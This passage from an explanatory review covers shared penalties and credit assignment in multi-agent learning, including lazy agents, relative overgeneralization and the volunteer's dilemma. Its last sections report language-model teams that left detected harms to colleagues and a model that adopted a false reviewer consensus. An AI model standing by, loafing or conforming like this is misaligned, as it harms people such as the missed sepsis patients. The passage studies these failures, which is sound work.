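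Suppose every agent in the example is careful half the time. An agent's carelessness adds 1.2 to the expected penalty. The table shows how hard this is for the agent to learn, and the third column gives the number of episodes it needs to estimate the increase with a standard error of 0.3.

| Agents | Share of the variation due to the agent itself | Episodes needed | Chance that carelessness looks better after 128 episodes |
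|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | about 270 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | about 1,420 | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | about 14,400 | 35% |

With an individual penalty that always fell on the right agent, 128 episodes would be enough in a group of any size.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how the variance of an agent's gradient estimate grows with the number of agents in a simple congestion game. Each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents share the penalty for overloading. The variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500, so it grew somewhat faster than the number of agents, about 640-fold compared with 300-fold.

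Yang and Liu also compared learning methods on a simulated cloud-computing service, where each agent assigns jobs to servers. With two agents, IPPO and a related method, MAPPO, did about as well on the shared return as Yang and Liu's method. With ten agents, IPPO and MAPPO scored about −29, despite training for 2.5 times as many episodes as the new method, which scored −9.7. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also uses a mathematical model of an efficient system to guide each agent's actions.

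The 1/n calculation assumes that the agents' harms are unrelated. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also derives variance that grows roughly linearly with *n*, but its formula includes the covariance between agents. If a storm makes every agent more likely to cause harm, their losses rise together, and the variance can grow with the square of *n*.

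If the designer applies the penalty only once per round, as in the original four-agent example, a bigger problem than noise is that an agent's care matters only when nobody else causes harm. If every agent is careful half the time, this happens in 39% of rounds for a group of ten and in about 0.003% for a group of a hundred. The larger group is penalized almost every round whatever one member does, so the return hardly varies, but an agent can learn almost nothing from it. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a similar example in which the variance falls as the group grows, but the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially.

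A better algorithm can't fully avoid this problem. Bagnell and Ng consider *n* agents that each choose between a right and a wrong action. The algorithm receives only the fraction that chose correctly. There are 2^n possible sets of right answers, but each trial can have only n + 1 results, so *m* trials can distinguish at most (n + 1)^m cases. They use this to prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that receives only the team's total reward needs a number of trials that grows almost in proportion to *n*. If it receives each agent's own reward, the number need only grow with the logarithm of *n*, provided that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours. A record of "harm" or "no harm" gives even less information than the team's total reward, since each trial has only two possible results.

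### How an agent becomes lazy

Noise slows learning, but an agent can become lazy even if its updates contain no noise. Suppose the better of the two footballers described earlier scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%, and only one can shoot in each attack. When the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.2 goals on average, so the update correctly makes that player shoot less. The gradient measures the value of a shot at the player's current skill and does not include what the player could gain from practice. If each player were rewarded only for its own goals, a shot would earn the weaker player 0.1 on average and a pass nothing, so it would keep shooting.

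An agent can end up doing little of the work even when a single algorithm controls the whole team. Sunehag and colleagues saw this in teams of two and introduced the term "lazy agent" for it. After one agent learned something useful, the other's exploration got in its way and reduced the team's reward, so the algorithm learned to have one work while the other did little.

They found a different problem when the two agents learned separately. Each could see only a small area around itself, so it often received rewards for things its partner had done out of sight. To separate the agents' contributions, Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to predict the team's return as a sum of two parts:

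Q ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2).

The network's prediction has two parts, one for each agent. Each part depends only on that agent's action a_i and the history h_i of what it has observed. The network learns both parts from the team reward alone. In one game, the team scored 3 points whenever an agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. When one agent was about to deliver an object, its part of the prediction rose, while the other agent's part mostly stayed flat.

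Across seven tasks, this decomposition did much better than separate learners or a central controller. But it still produced a lazy agent when the agents had to use a single narrow corridor. Giving both agents the same network weights helped, because two agents with the same policy behave alike in the same situation. With shared weights and a label for each agent's role, the team learned the corridor task perfectly.

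### A lazy partner in a language-model team

Shared weights didn't prevent laziness in the pair of language models that Zhang and colleagues studied. Each model's prompt gave it a role, so the same weights could produce an active planner and a passive reasoner.

To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything written in one step of the conversation and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. A small change meant the step had contributed little. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. This is a good test for blank or redundant replies, but it doesn't measure usefulness, since a mistake that misleads the partner also has a large influence.

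The training formula divides by the number of turns, which can strongly favor shorter conversations. If two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter conversation and 1/4 in the longer one. Unless something else offsets this, training reinforces the choice that led to the shorter conversation about twice as strongly. The common reward did not correct this, because a blank reply in a successful conversation earned as much credit as a useful one.

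Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias also favours the shorter of two conversations when both fail. Their formula suggests the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns also makes a negative signal stronger. The explanation therefore works best for problems that the planner can solve with little help.

To fix this, they removed the division by turns, added a reward for influence, and let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The influence reward is averaged over similar steps in different conversations so that it depends less on the exact wording. The reasoner earns a reward for restarting if ignoring the discarded work raises the model's confidence in a correct final answer or lowers its confidence in a wrong one.

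The table gives average scores over seven sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of model.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with prompts only | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Pair trained on the final result | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent trained on the final result | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Pair trained with the full remedy | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Joint training on the final result raised the average, but the pair still did worse than one model working alone. With the remedy, the pair did better than the single model. On the Olympiad problems, the smaller pair scored 52.3 with the full remedy and 42.6 without it. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score to 47.9, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3. Correcting the formula therefore helped, but much of the improvement depended on distinguishing useful turns from useless ones.

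### Learning from acts that nobody sees

A prevented harm is particularly hard to learn from because no penalty arrives and the other agents may never know that someone prevented it. Malenfant and Richards study a similar problem in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, where agents can't see the helpful acts that benefit them.

In one task, two agents move around a small grid that has a locked door for each of them but only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are opened, so an agent should drop the key for its partner after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and when it finds the key, it can't tell whether its partner has already used it. Keeping the key isn't free-riding, because an agent has no use for it once its own door is open.

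Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, including MAPPO, IPPO and several methods designed for credit assignment. With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With some, the agents still learned to open their own doors but rarely dropped the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

Showing each agent its own last action helped agents that used a plain policy-gradient method. When the collective reward arrived, they could remember that they had dropped the key, and they succeeded much more often than random agents. MAPPO and two credit-assignment methods still failed with the same information. An agent can therefore learn from a collective reward without seeing its partner's actions, but it may need to remember its own.

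The successful agents were still erratic, partly because the collective reward depends on a partner that is also learning. Malenfant and Richards added a corrective term to the update. The most stable version used only the agent's own policy, but it required the designer to separate the individual reward from the collective one. They couldn't fully explain why MAPPO and IPPO failed, and the main experiments involved only two agents, so it isn't clear how far the result extends.

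### When one common signal is enough

Agents trained only on a team reward have nevertheless matched or beaten methods built for credit assignment. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared MAPPO and IPPO with such methods on four sets of cooperative games. One of these methods was QMix, which also divides the team's value among its members but combines the parts more flexibly than by adding them. In a StarCraft battle with 27 agents, MAPPO won 94% of games, IPPO 70% and QMix 39%. In a football exercise with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMix in 8%.

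The algorithms Yu and colleagues used, MAPPO and IPPO, help agents deal with the noise by learning to predict the return and comparing the actual result with that prediction. If an agent was likely to be penalized anyway, the prediction already accounts for part of the penalty, and only the rest affects what the agent learns. MAPPO's prediction can use information about the whole team during training, while IPPO's uses only what one agent sees. This difference mattered more in larger groups. In the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, both algorithms averaged about 24 with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8.

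Yu and colleagues also gave all the agents in a team the same policy wherever they had the same observations and actions. Sharing a policy can offset almost all of the noise. In the example with additive harms, each of 100 separate learners needs about 14,400 episodes to estimate the benefit of care. If all 100 share one policy, each episode provides 100 noisy estimates of the same benefit, and their average is accurate enough after about 160 episodes. The language-model agents in *Avalon-M1*, which improved on a common reward, also shared their weights. Neither result shows that a common signal would work as well for a large group of agents with separate policies.

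Small teams can learn from a shared reward without sharing weights. When Ben-Gal and Tong trained three language models with separate adjustable weights, the shared reward raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 4.6 percentage points. Two signals that estimated each model's contribution raised it by 3.3 and 3.4 points, but the differences were too small to show which method was better. In teams of nine, models trained on an estimate of their own contribution did better than copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The shared reward also required smaller learning steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, 4 of 10 models trained on it ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of those trained on their own contribution did.

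A common signal also works better in short episodes, because each agent has fewer of its own actions to sort through when working out which ones mattered. Giving every word of a language model's answer the same credit is crude but workable for shorter tasks, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). In a long task, one bad early decision can bring the same penalty on dozens of good decisions that follow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that most published experiments with teams of language models involve 10 to 100 steps. But the Chinese company Moonshot has reported up to 1,500 coordinated steps and 100 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.5 system. Success with a common signal in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence that it would be enough at that scale.

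## Why shared penalties can teach agents to avoid useful actions

A harsh penalty can lead agents to give up the action their group most needs, even when they have learned exactly what average reward each action brings. This happens when the action succeeds only if partners do their part, because partners who are still learning often don't.

### The penalty game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied the problem in a two-player game in which both players always receive the same reward. Each player can choose one of two good actions, A or B, or a safe action.

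| | Partner plays A | Partner plays safe | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Player plays safe | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player plays B | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. However harsh it is, the best outcome is for both agents to play A or both to play B.

The players use Q-learning, in which each keeps an estimate Q(a) of what action *a* earns. After each round it updates

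Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ·(r − Q(a)),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and λ, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Early in training both players choose almost at random. Against a random partner, A and B each earn an average of (10 + k)/3 and the safe action earns 2/3. With k at −5, the good actions average 1.67 and look better. If k is below −8, the safe action looks better. At −20, A and B average −3.33.

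The preference for safety then sustains itself. Suppose k is −20 and each player chooses the safe action 80% of the time, A 10% of the time and B 10% of the time. The safe action now averages 1.6 and A averages −1. Once both players always play safe, the penalty never occurs, but neither has a reason to switch back, since a player who tries A alone gets 0 instead of 2. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties and found that the harsher the penalty, the less likely the players were to reach one of the best outcomes.

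In relative overgeneralization, a learner settles on a safe but inferior action because the better one brings a penalty whenever its partner fails to match it. More experience with the same partner doesn't help, because the learner's average reward for each action is already accurate for the way the partner behaves now. The average doesn't reflect what the action could earn if the partner behaved differently.

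Seeing the partner's choices doesn't help much either. Claus and Boutilier also tested players that kept a separate reward estimate for each of the nine combinations of actions, so they could learn that A with A gives a reward of 10. But to choose an action, these players averaged the estimates for each of their own actions, weighted by how often the partner had made each choice. These averages were nearly the same as before.

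Sharing a penalty can make agents more willing to take risks. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which both players receive 3 if both take a risky action, −6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If the partner takes the risk with probability *q*, taking it averages 9*q* − 6. Staying out averages −6*q*, because a player is also penalized for its partner's lone attempt. Taking the risk is therefore better when *q* is above 2/5. If only the player who made the lone attempt were penalized, staying out would average 0, and *q* would have to be above 2/3. The size of the penalty deters the players here, and sharing it weakens the effect because staying out no longer protects them.

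### Agents that stop hunting

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, tested the same problem in a longer task. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and each agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around it. At each step, an agent can move, stay still or try to catch a prey next to it. If two agents next to the same prey try at once, the team earns 10, and the prey and both agents leave the grid, so the team can make at most four captures, worth 40 in total. If an agent tries alone, the team loses a fixed amount.

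Without a penalty, Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition (VDN) did as well as the new method that Böhmer and colleagues proposed. As the penalty grew, some of the VDN training runs failed, and at 1.5 or more VDN failed completely. At a penalty of 2, agents trained with VDN, QMix or independent Q-learning all learned to leave the prey alone and ended with a return of zero.

This is partly because QMix and VDN both require that raising one agent's part of the estimate never lowers the team's total. Each agent must therefore rank its own actions the same way whatever its partners do. In the hunt, trying to catch the prey is the best action when a partner also tries and the worst when no partner does, so no single ranking is right in both cases.

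Later experiments used similar hunts with harsher penalties. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set the penalty at 2 and 4. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used penalties of up to 5, again with eight agents. Two of the older methods in the table are meant to avoid the restriction. Weighted QMix gives less weight in training to combinations of actions that look poor, and QTRAN adds a separate estimate for the team's joint action.

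| Method | Penalty 2 (2020) | Penalty 2 (2025) | Penalty 4 (2025) | Penalty 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMix | stops hunting | stops hunting | stops hunting | stops hunting |
| VDN | stops hunting | learns | fails | not reported |
| QTRAN | learns slowly | learns slowly | learns slowly | stops hunting |
| Weighted QMix | not reported | learns slowly | learns slowly | fails |
| The team's own new method | learns | learns | learns | learns |

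VDN failed at a penalty of 2 in one set of experiments and succeeded in the other, so the penalty at which agents learn to avoid the useful action depends both on the game and on details of training, such as how long the agents keep exploring.

### Learning the value of pairs of actions

Böhmer and colleagues' remedy is to give each pair of agents a value for every combination of their two actions. With eight agents there are 28 pairs, and the team's estimated return is

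Q(a) = (1/8)·Σ f_i(a_i) + (1/28)·Σ f_ij(a_i, a_j).

The first sum runs over agents and the second over pairs, so f_ij can be high when both agents try to catch a prey and low when only one does. Each agent has six actions, so a pair has 36 combinations, while the whole team has about 1.7 million.

The agents choose their actions by exchanging messages. Each message gives the best value the sender could contribute for each action the receiver might take. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. The agents therefore need to communicate whenever they act, not just during training, unless a central controller chooses for them.

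The method also needs enough experience with each pair of agents. One network estimated the values for all 28 pairs, so every successful capture improved the estimates for the other pairs. Learning was very slow when each pair had its own network. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the agents only in a ring, a line or a star, some training runs came close to the best possible return and others ended at zero. They suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures happened between agents with no link, so the estimates never reflected these successes and the agents soon stopped trying.

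Estimating values for pairs of agents may not be enough when success depends on a larger group. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty game to six agents. The team earned 6 if all six chose the same good action and lost 6 if they split between the two good actions without anyone choosing the safe one. Of the 729 possible combinations, 2 earned the full reward and 62 led to the penalty. Networks that estimated values for pairs, or even for groups of three, rated the two best combinations as bad because that reduced their error on the rest.

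Tao and colleagues instead remove the penalties from the calculation after the agents have found a tolerable action. In one of their examples, two agents face these payoffs:

| | Partner's action 1 | Partner's action 2 | Partner's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 5 |

In the first round of the calculation, the agents settle on the combination worth 5. The method then subtracts 5 from every payoff and sets any negative result to zero. Only the best combination still has a positive payoff, now 3, and the −12s around it have become zeros, so the agents find it easily in the second round. In a real task, the method needs a good estimate of the joint actions' values, and each agent has to know the team's previous choice before making its next one. It also can't help if agents almost never come across the best combination.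 In a test of this kind with five agents and eight actions each, it still beat the other methods, but the rewards had become too rare for it to find reliably.

### Optimistic exploration

Zhang and colleagues argue that the agents' data contribute to the problem as much as the restriction on their estimates does. They used a game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose the first of three actions, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 otherwise. QMix estimated the value of the best combination at −7.76 with random exploration, while the same kind of network estimated it at 7.8 with their optimistic exploration. The second network's estimates for the combinations worth 0 were much worse, at around −6.4, but its agents chose the best combination.

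In their method each agent has a second network, which estimates the best result an action can bring instead of the average. In its simplest form, the update is

f(a) ← f(a) + α·(r − f(a)) if r is greater than f(a),

and otherwise f(a) stays the same. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. A lone attempt that fails therefore leaves the estimate where it was. In theory, f(a) approaches the highest reward possible for the action, as long as partners sometimes do their part. In practice the network gives disappointing results a small weight instead of ignoring them, because its training targets are themselves estimates.

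The agent uses this network only to explore, and tries actions with higher optimistic estimates more often. Suppose catching has a scaled estimate of 2 and five other actions have 0. The agent then tries to catch in 60% of its exploratory moves, instead of 17% when it explores at random. When two such agents both explore, they try to catch together 36% of the time instead of 3%. The ordinary network is therefore trained on many more captures, and its estimate for catching rises.

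Optimistic players need a way to choose between equally good options. In the penalty game, A and B both have a best result of 10, so two purely optimistic players keep choosing different ones and incurring the penalty. In Claus and Boutilier's test with the penalty k set to −10, players that also considered how likely their partner was to match each action reached a best outcome every time.

Zhu and colleagues make agents that never share information learn optimistically. Each agent predicts a range of situations that could follow its action, samples 15 of them and learns from the most promising one. They tested this method on a task where two agents must enter a target area together and both lose reward if one enters alone. When the penalty rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the method's average return fell from −15.7 to −18.0. The average return of another method, which learns more slowly from worse-than-expected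 results than from better-than-expected ones, fell from −19.1 to −50.1.

This remedy could be dangerous when the penalty is for harm. In the four-agent example, a careless agent usually causes no harm, so the best result of carelessness is 0. Taking care reduces the agent's reward by 1, so the best result of care is −1. An agent that learns only from the best result of each action will therefore be careless, however large the penalty. Zhu and colleagues derived their method for environments without chance events, although it also did well in one test that included them. Zhang and colleagues' agents would be less prone to this problem because they use ordinary averages to make their final choices.

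### Starting with a smaller penalty

Agents can also learn to cooperate before they face the full penalty. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) first trains agents with little or no penalty until their performance stops improving, then restores the full penalty and continues training the same networks. If the agents still fail, it adds a stage with an intermediate penalty before trying the full one again.

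The agents also keep their stored experiences from the earlier stage, because early failures under the full penalty could otherwise quickly undo what they had learned. In the hunting game, agents that kept these experiences did better than agents that kept only their networks.

At a penalty of 2, this training enabled QMix to solve the hunt with eight agents, and it needed only one stage without a penalty. Shi and colleagues then used 16 agents and 16 prey on a larger grid and required three agents for each capture. Only the agents trained in stages succeeded, while QMix without the stages, weighted QMix and QPLEX failed. In simulated robots, training in stages also helped policy-gradient methods, though one of the two they tested had much less trouble with harsh penalties even without it.

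The designer must be able to identify the penalty in the reward and adjust it. If the penalty is for harm, agents also go unpenalized for causing harm during the first stage of training. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not where the agents could hurt someone.

### From failed coordination to harm

These experiments punish agents for failing to coordinate, and nobody outside the team can be harmed. They show that a harsh shared penalty can suppress useful activity, but not how much it would do so in a safety setting. That depends partly on how the harm happens. If it happens when one robot lifts a load and its partner lets go, the situation resembles the hunting game, and the robots may learn not to lift. If a careless partner can cause the harm alone, an agent that stops working is still penalized, so stopping protects it less.

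An agent may also have good reason to stop working. Suppose careful work earns each of the four agents 1 per round after the cost of care, but a careful agent still causes an accident with probability 0.02. If its three partners are working carefully, an agent that also works raises the probability of a shared penalty by 0.02·0.98³, or about 0.019. It does better to stop once the penalty exceeds about 53. No change to the learning method would fix this, because stopping is then the agent's best choice. An individual penalty would have the same effect above 50. A designer who raises the penalty to deter rare carelessness could therefore end up with agents that do nothing.

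Milder penalties need not reduce useful work. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tested five agents that sometimes conflicted by choosing the same task. Subtracting 1 from the training reward for each agent that lost out in a conflict reduced conflicts by 4% to 22%, depending on the learning method, while the team's reward from its tasks changed by less than 0.4%. In the cooking game Overcooked, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents trained without a penalty for poor coordination worked worst with unfamiliar partners. A moderate penalty helped considerably, but a very large one helped less because it discouraged useful behavior.

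Shi and colleagues' StarCraft experiments come closer to a penalty for harm. The usual StarCraft reward counts damage to the enemy but not the team's own losses, which is one reason that good results with it are weak evidence of how agents cope with harsh penalties. When they made the team's losses count as much as the enemy's, QMix and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps, and weighted QMix succeeded on only one. Agents that had first trained without the penalty won nearly every battle on all four. They also suffered less damage than QMix agents trained on the usual reward, so they had become more careful while still fighting.

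## Why agents notice a harm and leave it to others

So far, each agent could only be careful or careless in its own work. Suppose each can also stop a partner's mistake before it does harm. Under a shared penalty, all the agents benefit if one of them steps in, but the one that does may give up some of its own reward. Each may therefore earn more by leaving it to another agent, and sometimes nobody steps in.

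### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game of this kind. Each of *n* agents chooses at the same time whether to give up *c*, and if none does, every agent loses *F*, which is larger than *c*. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) covers versions that need several volunteers. In these versions, as with a shared penalty, every member loses the same amount if too few volunteer, and those who did volunteer also lose *c*.

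In the public goods game, a player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent should act if nobody else will and otherwise stand by. The game therefore has *n* equilibria in which one agent acts and the rest stand by. Each is efficient, because the group loses only *c* in total, but the agents need some way to settle which of them will act.

If they have no way to settle it and all behave alike, they can only randomise. Suppose each agent stands by with probability *q*. An agent that acts loses *c*. An agent that stands by loses F if all *n* − 1 others also stand by, so its expected loss is F·q^(n−1). Agents are willing to randomise only if these two losses are equal:

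F·q^(n−1) = c, so q = (c/F)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/F)^(n/(n−1)). The table uses a cost of c = 1 and a loss of F = 10. For comparison, the last column assumes that every agent tries to maximise the group's total payoff instead of its own.

| Agents | Chance that each stands by | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts if all maximise the group's total |
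|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 46% | 4.6% | 2.1 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 | 0.6% |

Adding agents makes the harm more likely, even though any one of them could stop it. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches *c*/F, which is 10% here. Effort is also wasted, since on average about two agents act when one would be enough. Diekmann points out that the agents do very badly in this equilibrium. Each has an expected loss of *c*, the same as if it always acted, so it gains nothing from having partners.

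The last column shows how much of the risk comes from free-riding. If agents counted the losses of all *n* members, they would stand by less often, until q^(n−1) fell to *c*/(nF). They would still fail occasionally because they can't coordinate, but the risk would stay below 1%. Most of the 7.7% risk for ten agents is therefore due to free-riding.

A designer can reduce the risk that nobody acts by raising the penalty. If each of the ten agents lost 100 instead of 10, that risk would fall from 7.7% to 0.6%. Dividing a penalty of 10 among the ten would again remove the incentive to act, because each agent would lose only 1. In this model, agents stand by only because pressing the button lowers their own reward. Without that loss, *q* is zero and somebody always acts.

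Agents that learn separately may not stay in the symmetric equilibrium. If one agent acts slightly more often, its partner does better by acting less, which gives the first agent even more reason to act. Two separate learners therefore tend to divide into a volunteer and a bystander, much like the kitchen agents, one of which always ended up idle. Agents that share one policy and see the same situation can't divide the roles this way, so the formula predicts their behaviour better.

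### What human bystanders do

Psychologists were studying bystanders before Diekmann described the game. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students overheard what they took to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people, whom they couldn't see, could hear it too. Participants took longer to report the emergency when they thought others had heard it. According to *bystander apathy*, a page from an online psychology course, 85% responded when they thought they were alone with the victim, compared with 31% when they thought there were four other bystanders.

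If five people each independently have a 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 84%. This is about the same as the chance that a lone person responds, so these figures don't show that a victim is worse off in a crowd.

As *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) explains, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that in a larger group, each member is less likely to act and the group is less likely to produce a volunteer. Experiments support the first prediction but usually not the second.

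*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) tested both with 80 people in Copenhagen. In each round, a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped, which took 4 points from the helper. One, two or four bystanders each chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. The bystanders had no financial stake in the victim's points, so their only reason to help was concern for the victim or a wish to behave well.

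| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Average wait in seconds | Victims who received help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 5.6 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 9.5 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 11.0 | 98.2% |

The averages count people who never helped as waiting the full 20 seconds. Campos-Mercade uses the delays to distinguish two explanations. Diffusion of responsibility, as psychologists use the term, means that a person feels less bad about not helping when others are present. That could explain why some people refuse to help, but not why so many others help only after several seconds. The delay makes sense if they hope someone else will help first.

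The victims did better in larger groups because people differ. About 30% of the participants never helped, and a lone bystander is much more likely to be one of these people than a group of four is to be made up entirely of them. The equilibrium formula assumes that everyone is alike, which is a poor assumption about students but may be a better one about copies of the same language model. If one copy tends to ignore a certain kind of problem, the others probably do too, so adding copies gives less protection than adding people would.

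The formula also fails in very large human groups. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged it only in the smallest groups.

People may also stand by when they aren't trying to save effort. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model a person who is unsure whether helping is appropriate, such as a bus passenger wondering whether to offer someone a seat. If each of N people might disapprove with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does is

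s = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

The person acts if the expected pride from a welcome act outweighs the expected embarrassment from an unwelcome one. If embarrassment hurts twice as much as pride pleases, the person acts only when *s* is below one third. With *r* at 0.12, *s* is 32% for three people and 40% for four, so adding the fourth person stops this bystander from helping, even though nobody in the model hopes that someone else will act.

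Ng and Clifton then let people learn from reactions, which made the bystander effect stronger. In a typical simulation where people learned only from their own attempts, bad reactions raised a person's estimate of the risk until that person stopped helping. The person never tried again, and so never learned that helping might be welcome. But if everyone started with a low enough estimate, they could all keep helping.

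Ng and Clifton compared their models with 42 experiments and observational studies. Many mechanisms would produce a similar decline in helping as groups grow, so a good fit doesn't rule out free-riding. Their explanation also can't account for the delays in Campos-Mercade's experiment, where participants were anonymous and knew exactly how much the victim was losing. The explanation applies best to ambiguous situations that aren't dangerous. In clear emergencies with competent witnesses, the bystander effect often shrinks or reverses.

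Artificial agents could learn a similar reluctance without feeling embarrassment. If a designer penalises false alarms, a few early mistakes could teach an agent to stop raising alarms, and it would then have no chance to learn that some alarms prevent harm.

### Language models that expect someone else to check

An agent might become less careful because it expects others to correct its mistakes. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested something close to this with three language models. Each model had to find an identifier by following a chain of facts, and the prompt also contained a wrong answer. In some trials, they told the model that other models would review its answer and correct any errors, but no other models took part.

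Mentioning one reviewer changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 25%.

Prompts that mentioned two or more reviewers also stated that the reviewers had unanimously agreed on the wrong answer. With these prompts, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. Conformity explains the failures better than "cognitive loafing", Shehata and Li's term, because most of the large drops appeared only with the false consensus. The models had no harm to prevent and no real peers to leave it to, so this experiment can't show whether they would stand by in a working team.

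### A team of nine and a fatal mistake

Srinivasan and colleagues studied working teams. In the sepsis task introduced earlier, the agents built their program from 400 patient records. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of the patients who had sepsis and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

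One version of the experiment gave the whole task to a single agent. In the other, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could run the complete program and read the shared files, but they could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models, and every agent in a team used the same model.

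They also had agents build a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. Its goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the recommendations and to attract at least five million views. These goals conflicted too, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The safety score is the share of sepsis patients the program treats, or the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent.

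| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The Mythos Preview teams' programs missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 points. The most capable model had the largest gap on this task and the smallest on the other, so neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicts how safely a team of its copies will work.

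Srinivasan and colleagues examined whether diffusion of responsibility could explain the gap, using the term informally to mean that agents are less ready to act when they are in a team. They had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, saw evidence of harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether an agent left the repair to a colleague or argued that none was needed. It had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgments, but it had to support every positive answer with a quotation.

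On average, at least one agent on the team saw evidence of harm in only about 27% of the sepsis runs, so many of the failures began before any agent knew of a problem. Each coder could finish its part without running the whole program, and a harm that no agent looks for can go unreported even if every agent would have acted on it.

Across all five models, a single agent's sepsis program scored 24.1 points higher than a team's. Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for the three behaviours one at a time. The gap fell to 18.4 points after they controlled for testing, to 16.8 points when they added discovering harm, and to 3.9 points when they added attempts to fix the harm. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

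That figure is not a causal estimate. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, so the team structure did cause the lower scores. But they only observed who tested and repaired the program, and something else about a run could have affected both its score and the testing and repair.

The explanation also worked much less well for the news recommender, where the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12.4-point gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Teams discovered misinformation in only about 7% of their runs, so differences in how they responded to it could not affect the gap much. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain most of the failure on one task but little of it on another.

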